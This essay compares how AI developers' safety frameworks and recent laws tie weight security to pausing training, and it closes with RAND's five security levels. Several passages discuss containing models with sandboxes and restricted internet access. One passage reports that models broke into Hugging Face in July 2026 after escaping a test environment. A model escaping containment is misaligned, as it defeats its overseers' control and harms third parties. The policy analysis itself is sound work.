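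That is an honest reason, but the two changes together removed a good deal of protection. At threefold a year, six months of untracked gains amount to about 1.7-fold. Combined with a fourfold increase in compute, they come to 6.9-fold, more than the old margin would have covered. The new policy had only a requirement that a model be "sufficiently far" below the threshold, and informal forecasts of how much it would improve before the next assessment. If a model was just under the threshold, the official responsible for the policy was allowed, but not required, to order the next assessment before a fourfold increase.

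In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before training models at the level below. It had found that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. A missing definition of ASL-4 would no longer be enough to stop training.

Section 6.2 of the policy sets out the terms of a pause. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, those terms applied when a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide immediately. That version also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

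The company could begin with interim measures if they gave "the same level of assurance" as the full standard. For example, it could store the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve such measures themselves, but had to share their plan with the board and the Trust.

If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. This was firmer than the 2023 wording, under which senior staff would only have considered deletion. But Anthropic thought it unlikely that it would have to delete them, and the people who judged the interim measures ran the company that would lose the model.

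Until the full security standard was in place, Anthropic would also not train any model with "comparable or greater capabilities". A footnote defines this as equal or greater effective compute. If a model trained with 100 units of effective compute needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic could start another training run but would have to stop it at 100 units. Storing the first model on an isolated network would avoid having to delete it, but on a plain reading would not let the second run continue past 100 units.

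Under the same footnote, training could continue once the ASL-3 security standard was in place, whether or not the safeguards against misuse by customers were ready.

The promise about finances is missing from the commitments on internal governance in version 2.2. Anthropic instead committed to prepare procedures for a pause, run exercises, and warn people inside the company that a pause might happen. These preparations are useful, but they don't cover the financial cost of a pause.

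Anthropic also broadened the exception. The 2023 policy described a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Under version 2.2, the exception applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, while acknowledging the overall danger and pressing the US government to act.

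### Does a security condition commit a company to pause?

Soon after Anthropic published the first version of its policy, people on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued about whether the company had promised to pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thought it plainly had. He told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", but added that the conditions and safeguards were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

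Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum, objected that the security measures were a checklist that Anthropic already knew how to complete and could complete whenever it liked. He took a pause to mean that Anthropic wanted to continue scaling but was unable to. The security work would cost money, but he could not see it putting Anthropic in that position. He added that OpenAI had promised to spend a share of its computing power on alignment research, and that nobody would call that a commitment to pause.

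Hubinger accepted that people know in principle how to carry out such measures, but he thought it mattered that Anthropic had to finish the work before it had an ASL-3 model. If the model was ready to train and the security was not, training would have to wait. He agreed that this was fairly weak as a commitment to pause. He also thought that a model only just at ASL-3 would pose little risk if Anthropic kept it without deploying it, and that much would depend on how Anthropic defined ASL-4.

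Hubinger seems right about the wording. A driver who promises not to drive until he has fastened his seat belt has made a real promise, which will delay him if the belt is stuck. But Habryka was right that nobody should expect such a promise to keep the driver at home. If a company controls when security work starts and how much it spends on it, the condition mostly affects its planning. Defenders of the policy saw this as an advantage, because a company that wants to avoid a pause has a reason to start security work early.

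Habryka and Hubinger turned their disagreement into a bet. Habryka opened a market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments...*, on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money. Traders bet on whether the commitments, as they stood on 28 October 2023, would pause scaling for at least a month. Habryka and Hubinger would judge the outcome together, with five other people available if they disagreed. Traders put the chance of a pause at 21 percent at one point and 11 percent later.

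Those prices are weak evidence about what Anthropic would do, but the terms of the bet show how hard it is to tell whether such a promise has had any effect. Hubinger was not sure that Anthropic would announce an internal pause. One trader worried that the company might stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and resume, which would count as a pause without making anyone much safer. Habryka said that if Anthropic replaced its security commitments, he would settle the market as "no" unless the new ones were more or less strictly stronger, because the original commitments would not really have mattered.

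Habryka's checklist argument, that the security condition was too easy to meet to cause a pause, applied to ASL-3. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that security for ASL-4 would require new research and several years of planning, which a company cannot finish just by deciding to. Habryka came to think this later requirement was too hard for Anthropic to keep. He argued that no company could protect its weights from state hackers without drastic measures, so Anthropic would change the rule before it had to comply.

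Anthropic changed the rule in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if nobody else did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Habryka calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

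## How other developers and the law word the condition

Anthropic's original promise linked a test, a security standard and an activity that had to stop. Other developers have mostly linked them more loosely, and lawmakers have largely left the wording to the companies. What a policy or law can achieve depends on what triggers the duty, how much security it requires, which activity has to stop, and who decides. Companies often revise their policies, so the date of a version matters.

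### OpenAI's two thresholds

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to create a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it would create a danger without precedent, for example by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

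OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" while it is developing a model that reaches its High threshold. At High, the other safeguards can wait until release, but at Critical OpenAI requires them during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Requiring security this early fits the argument that a thief can take the weights before any customer sees the model. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls at High. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

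However, OpenAI does not state explicitly, as Anthropic did, that it must pause development at High if it lacks the required controls. That presumably follows from its requirement to have them during development.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not specified any. On its own, this condition would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down a standard it did not yet meet. A separate rule mostly prevents this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, though OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI also doesn't specify, as Anthropic did, whether the halt covers only the model that crossed the threshold or every model of similar ability.

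The timing of the tests weakens the condition further. OpenAI tests models before it deploys them. It tests partway through training only if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, and it chooses which saved copy to test. It sets no fixed interval between tests, such as the fourfold increase in effective compute that Anthropic uses. A model could therefore pass the Critical threshold during training without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

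OpenAI partly makes up for this by requiring extra protection for models it forecasts will reach Critical. This trigger is sensible because it can apply before the dangerous model exists, but it depends on someone making the forecast. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that the framework hardly mentions forecasting and adds no safety margin to test results to account for abilities the testers failed to bring out.

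OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The critique advises assuming that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and under these arrangements only the board could prevent that.

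### The controls that OpenAI lists

OpenAI requires six groups of security practices for models with High capability:

- It must keep an up-to-date analysis of who might attack, from inside or outside, and how they might reach a model.
- It must have several overlapping barriers, including guarded data centres, separated networks and encryption.
- Staff may have only the access their jobs require, must log in with more than one form of proof from managed devices, and may need extra approval to reach a High model.
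- Engineers must review code for weaknesses, check outside suppliers and get more than one person's approval for changes to critical infrastructure.
- Security staff must be on call around the clock, fix known flaws and hire or assign people to attack the company's own systems.
- Outside auditors must check the controls regularly, and OpenAI must publish a summary of the findings.

The security practices OpenAI lists are sound, and the company aligns them with established standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. But OpenAI doesn't name the attackers that the controls should stop. "Strictly limited" access could mean ten people or five hundred. A company could follow every item on the list and still have its weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

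The critique therefore concludes that nobody can use principles like these to evaluate a level of security. Its author wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expected to resist and those it did not, publish the results of test attacks, and disclose past incidents. One concrete rule would have been to make it really hard even for staff to download the weights. That is easier to check than a commitment to layered defences, because a tester can try to download the weights.

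OpenAI treats containment separately. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model itself before "large-scale internal deployment". These may include limiting the model's access to the internet and to passwords, and running it in a sandbox, a closed environment for untrusted software. OpenAI suggests testing these safeguards by having models attack deliberately weakened versions of them. But containment is only one of five ways to meet the requirement, and OpenAI can rely on "one or more" of them, such as evidence that the model reliably follows instructions.

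The wording also may not cover testing, since a test is arguably not a large-scale internal deployment. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment.

### A second framework, written for regulators

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new document as an application of the relevant parts.

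The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The newer framework also covers harm from the "storage" of a model, which is relevant to model theft.

The newer document covers smaller harms but sets weaker consequences. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI "may" approve the model for continued development and internal use. This implies that OpenAI could withhold approval for development, but does not commit it to doing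 so.

The security measures are somewhat more specific than those of 2025. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them, and lists approval by several people among its access controls. It screens and trains staff, and by default it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. The sandboxing helps with both theft and containment because it limits the routes by which a thief could take the weights out or a model could escape. Again, OpenAI doesn't say which attackers the measures should defeat.

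### The rewrite that had not appeared by December

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI does not seem to have published version 3 of the framework by the start of December.

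OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its *Path to Astra* put a model at that level on 1 September, while version 2 was still in place.

OpenAI has announced new rules in a series of posts. In its August post, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any research task that runs code written by a model. It also designed its network controls so that one compromised task or service should not be enough to reach the internet. Models thought to have Critical cyber capability need the strictest protections. These rules apply directly to training and testing, so they are more relevant to containment than anything in version 2.

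OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, goes further by proposing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A run could then continue only if OpenAI had shown it to be safe, whereas under version 2 it continues unless a threshold stops it. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and it was still working on the framework that would make the practice a rule.

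By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and again before release. It also called training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach. A review between stages does not in itself stop a run that is still in the research stage. OpenAI writes only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review and oversee its decisions.

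OpenAI has also proposed a condition for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

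One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can calculate it throughout pretraining, without stopping to run a separate test of hacking or biology. But it does not measure danger directly, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. The proposed criteria for the first limit concern how well people can monitor the models, not how well a company protects its weights. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the proposal.

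### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind is more precise than OpenAI about how much security it wants. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* define critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection, and pair them with recommended security levels on RAND's five-level scale, where higher levels protect against more capable attackers.

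It recommends level 2 for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for one that greatly accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate that research. One reason to guard an automated researcher more closely than a model that helps with weapons is that a thief could use it to build further dangerous models, as Anthropic had warned in 2023.

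Google DeepMind writes a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, which is set below a critical capability level to give early warning. If the available protections are inadequate, the plan may include putting deployment or further development on hold, but falling short of the recommended security level does not trigger a pause automatically. The company's own governance bodies decide. It presents the security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do.

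Google DeepMind sets a firmer condition on release than on training. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before making it generally available. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. Google DeepMind has the clearest security target of the companies compared here, but the target is only weakly linked to training.

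### Meta's promise to stop

Meta's promise in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 sounds much stronger. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. At the high threshold, one step lower, Meta would keep developing the model but would not release it.

Meta's critical threshold is difficult to reach because the model has to "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of the company's catastrophic scenarios, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. A model that only makes such an attack much easier counts as high. Read literally, "uniquely" might also exclude a model from the critical label if a rival's model could already do the same.

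Poor security does not trigger Meta's stop either. Meta promised to protect a critical model against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, but these protections are part of its response after a model reaches the threshold. A developer with weak security could therefore continue training a model rated high rather than critical. Meta's leadership makes the judgement. The wording suited a company that was then publishing the weights of its main models, since releasing the weights also meant giving up their security.

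### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft's promise is shorter but goes further. If the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, its February 2025 framework commits it to pausing both development and deployment until better protections become available. The promise covers security because theft is one of the risks that Microsoft must mitigate. Its executives judge when the protections are sufficient.

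In a framework from the same month, Amazon committed not to deploy a model that exceeded its critical capability thresholds unless appropriate safeguards were in place. It described its security practices at length but did not make them a condition for continuing to train.

In August 2025, xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. A tester can check this claim, but it leaves out the states that could most easily use a stolen model. To decide whether to release a model, xAI relied largely on tests of how the model behaves, including how often it answers dangerous questions that it should refuse. These tests do not measure how secure the model's weights are. xAI might temporarily shut down a system in an emergency, but it did not promise to pause training until its security improved.

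### The European Union's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

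Companies that sign must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, the company's own insiders, and any other attackers it expects. The goal must also take account of the models' current and expected capabilities. The company must then implement protections that meet the goal, though it may phase them in as a model grows more capable.

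This fills the main gap in OpenAI's list of controls, because a company can fail to meet a goal that names attackers. But each company writes its own goal and can leave out foreign states if it does not expect them to attack. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is a reasonable application of the open-weights objection.

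The Code's condition for proceeding is broader than its security commitment. A signatory may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, or if it expects them to become unacceptable soon, it must reduce them first. The security commitment covers the risks from theft, so a signatory that considered the theft of its partly trained model unacceptably dangerous would have to reduce that risk to an acceptable level before continuing.

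The Code's examples of what to do are restricting a model's availability on the market or withdrawing it, adding protections and assessing the risks again. They don't include stopping a training run. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that misjudges its security could therefore be fined, a penalty that no company framework imposes.

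### California and New York require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state sets no minimum level of security and does not require a halt.

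But the developer also has to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which gives companies a reason to promise less. California can enforce a developer's written commitment to stop training when its security falls short, but it has little to enforce if the developer writes only that it takes security seriously.

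The document a company chooses therefore matters. OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, but the explicit halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two together describe its practices, so the state could argue that the halt counts under the law, though its case would be easier if the halt were in the designated document.

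SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone might therefore go unreported under this requirement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban applied only to deployment, so a company could have kept training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that replaced the ban with requirements to publish a framework and report incidents, which brought the act close to California's law.

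California has also brought a legal claim that does not depend on a company's own promises. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

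Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, a court could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not do. His claims are still allegations, and they concern containment rather than stolen weights.

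### Which wordings reach a training run

| Text | Trigger | Security required | What must stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Listed controls at High; no standard yet for Critical | Release at High; further development at Critical | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Unacceptable remaining risk | Listed controls | Release | OpenAI, with board oversight |
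| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical capability level | RAND level 2, 3 or 4, as a recommendation | Release without an approved safety case; possibly development | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta (February 2025) | Unique help towards a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent | Protection against theft where practicable | Development | Company leadership |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Protection in proportion to risk | Development and release | Executives |
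| Amazon (February 2025) | Critical capability threshold | Listed practices | Release | Senior leadership |
| xAI (August 2025) | Mainly tests of behaviour | Enough to stop motivated non-state thieves | Release; possibly a running system | xAI |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Unacceptable systemic risk | Enough to meet the company's own goal | Development, release or use | Company, supervised by the AI Office |
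| California's SB 53 | Size of developer and model | Disclosure of practices | Only what the company's framework promises to stop | Company; attorney general enforces |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Size of developer and model | Disclosure of practices | No halt of its own | Company; state enforces |

Suppose a developer is halfway through a training run. Tests show that the model can break into well-defended systems without help, and the security team believes a criminal group could steal the weights.

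OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would class the model as Critical and require development to stop at least until OpenAI had set a standard for protecting it. Microsoft would have to pause if its executives concluded that they could not reduce the risk enough. A company that had signed the EU Code could not continue until it judged the risk acceptable. Meta would have to stop only if the model uniquely enabled a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent. Google DeepMind would have to write a plan, which need not include a halt. Amazon and xAI could finish the run but could not release the model without the safeguards they had promised. The California law would require the developer to do whatever it had promised in its published framework.

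OpenAI's commitment to halt at Critical is the firmest of these because it depends on what the model can do. Microsoft's promise and the EU Code depend on how much risk remains after protection, so a company can avoid stopping by judging its own security more favourably. OpenAI can still avoid halting by finding that the model is not Critical, but an outside tester with access to the model could challenge that finding without inspecting the company's defences.

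A promise to stop training is also harder to police than a promise to delay a release, because customers and rivals notice a release, while a training run can continue for months without outsiders knowing that it has begun. None of these texts requires a developer to announce publicly, before releasing a model, that its training run has passed a threshold.

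## What level of security would be adequate

Many of the policies and laws that make security a condition don't specify which attackers it has to stop. A company that can keep out amateurs may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service, so whether its security is adequate depends on the attacker. The developer has to work out who would try to steal the model and what it would take to stop them.

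The usual guide to what it takes to stop a given attacker is RAND's report on model weights (2024), whose scale Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use. RAND left others to decide which attackers a particular model should be protected against. In their later work on know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise left each organisation to weigh a secret's value and potential for misuse against the cost of guarding it.

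### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists, including government security staff and people who run security at AI companies. With their help, it sorted attacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them:

1. Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
3. Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and a company's own disgruntled employees.
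4. Standard operations by the leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 of them a year.
5. The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

RAND put employees in the same class as criminal gangs because stopping either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, so a company that can keep out a gang may still be unable to stop its own engineers.

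The classes describe operations rather than organisations. An agency that runs a hundred standard operations a year may also run one or two top-priority ones, and it chooses the targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of anything public. An agency that considers a model worth a standard operation today may consider it worth a top-priority one after the next training run. The developer would then need better security even if no attacker had become more skilful.

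### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over someone's credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, including using a model's answers to copy it. The other four are eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, physical intrusion, tampering with what suppliers provide, and recruiting or coercing people.

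The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and human agents. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states, and RAND suspected that many companies had never considered them.

Spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. If a company guards its main servers well but leaves a spare copy of the weights on an ordinary server, a thief can take that copy. The known thefts and break-ins at AI companies already span at least three of the nine categories.

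RAND gave reasons to think its estimates understate the danger. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and capable states probably have methods that nobody has catalogued. RAND also assumed that the thief was a foreign state working in secret, but a company's weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services carry out such operations at home.

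### The five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker, and listed the minimum measures each level requires. Higher levels include all the measures of the lower ones.

| Level | Representative measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training | Not specified |
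| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; guarded data centres; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; approval by several people; an insider threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor | 4 |
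| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

The number of layers matters because a thief has to get through all of them. A thief with a one in three chance of getting past any single layer would get through two layers 11 percent of the time, four about 1 percent of the time, and eight less than once in 6,000 attempts. This holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, the thief only has to corrupt that administrator.

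The levels also require different kinds of security. SL2 consists mostly of routine security practices, carefully applied, and doesn't address insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has some access or has studied its systems for longer than the people who built them. At SL4, it moves its most important defences from software into hardware, which may require it to set up its data centres differently.

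RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the top level, than for the others. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers each level is meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. Some experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The list of SL5 measures is therefore an informed compromise rather than a guarantee.

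Even a system that stops most attempts may fail if there are enough of them. If a standard operation by a state has a 5 percent chance of success and a developer faces 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. (Real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from failures.) A developer that aims for SL4 needs to consider how many agencies are trying as well as how capable they are.

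### Why RAND considered SL5 out of reach

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Developers have to serve customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. It recommended developing an AI version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes with secret keys without revealing them. RAND avoided measures that required new research, but companies would still have had to develop many of the measures on its SL5 list, and some could take years.

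RAND also expected companies to need help from national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives several reasons. A company cannot run a counterintelligence operation against foreign agents trying to infiltrate it. It also has too little incentive to pay for SL5, because each extra layer costs much more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the public. According to the agenda, companies also cannot build the necessary physical isolation on their own. This last claim is the most doubtful, because a company can disconnect a building from the internet without a government's permission.

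Checking staff is a more serious obstacle, because a company can interview an applicant's former colleagues but can't search an intelligence agency's files. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, with interviews, monitoring and restrictions that continue after people leave. They call this the strongest feasible private imitation of a government security clearance, but don't know whether it is good enough.

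### What has changed since 2024

RAND has since become more optimistic about securing the facilities that run trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for them and concludes that companies could build it now with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses links that carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. In return, operators have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

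This proposal helps least with the problem a training pause is meant to solve. During training, engineers constantly change the software and study unfinished versions of the model, which is hard to do when the software is fixed and access is restricted. The proposal is also still a design, and RAND recommends working out the details and building prototypes next.

Thiergart and colleagues do cover training in their draft standard, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip providers and data centre operators. By 2028 or 2029, the Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

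The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, covers the measures that take longest to prepare. A developer would train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines run only code that staff have tested and signed. Large amounts of data would move between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

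Another obstacle is the chips, which would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer or opened the chip itself. Current commercial chips do not meet this standard, and their makers do not claim that they resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so an AI developer has to approach its suppliers long before it needs the features.

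These lead times affect how long a pause would last. Even if the Task Force succeeds, a developer that has prepared fully in advance may need six months to reach SL5. A developer that starts ordering hardware only when its model becomes dangerous could have to wait years.

Public standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protections and offers basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the government to go much further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The effort would cover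 hardware, software, people, facilities and integrated security operations. Software alone is a large task, because leading laboratories' code can run to billions of lines, according to IFP.

Companies do not publish which security level they have reached. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. His guess is consistent with a 2025 report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, which concluded that neither the data centres nor the laboratories of the day could prevent a state from stealing weights. Both judgements may be out of date, but SL5 is two levels above where Thiergart placed most companies.

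### Which models need which level

Anthropic has tried to match security to what a model can do for longer than any other developer. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic required ASL-2 security to withstand opportunists. ASL-3 security had to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and impossible for states "without significant expense". Anthropic counted hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as non-state attackers but excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

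These standards resemble RAND's SL2 and SL3 because Anthropic consulted the RAND team before its report came out. The phrase about expense is less useful than it sounds. RAND warns that states maintain and reuse hacking tools, so one more theft may cost a state far less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. But one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The change also put ASL-3 below RAND's SL3, which has to cover insiders.

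In 2023, Anthropic only sketched the security it would require for ASL-4. It wrote that theft should be "prohibitively costly" for states, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Its examples included buildings that meet intelligence agencies' standards and software protection suitable for top-secret information. RAND later placed equivalent protection at SL5, so the sketch was closer to SL5 than to SL4.

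In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic instead recommends security standards for the whole industry:

- If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft.
- If a model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, they should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
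- If a model can replace a company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress, they should also have roughly SL4.

For known weapons, this is a lower standard than that of the 2023 policy, which required protection against non-state attackers in general. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. For the most capable models, SL4 is also a lower target than the one sketched in 2023, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard unilaterally.

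The 2026 recommendations are stricter in other respects. For automated research, developers should be able to restrain insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Protection against theft would not be enough, because a chief executive has no need to steal the weights. The 2023 sketch treated employees mainly as possible accomplices in a theft, whereas the 2026 recommendations also cover employees who misuse internal tools or secretly modify a model.

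The recommendation of SL4 for automated research is hard to reconcile with the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic wants a strong argument that stealing weights won't make even teams backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND designed SL4 to stop such states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones, and a model that could replace a leading laboratory's researchers would surely be a top priority. The SL5 Task Force cites a laboratory approaching full automation of AI research as a primary reason to build SL5.

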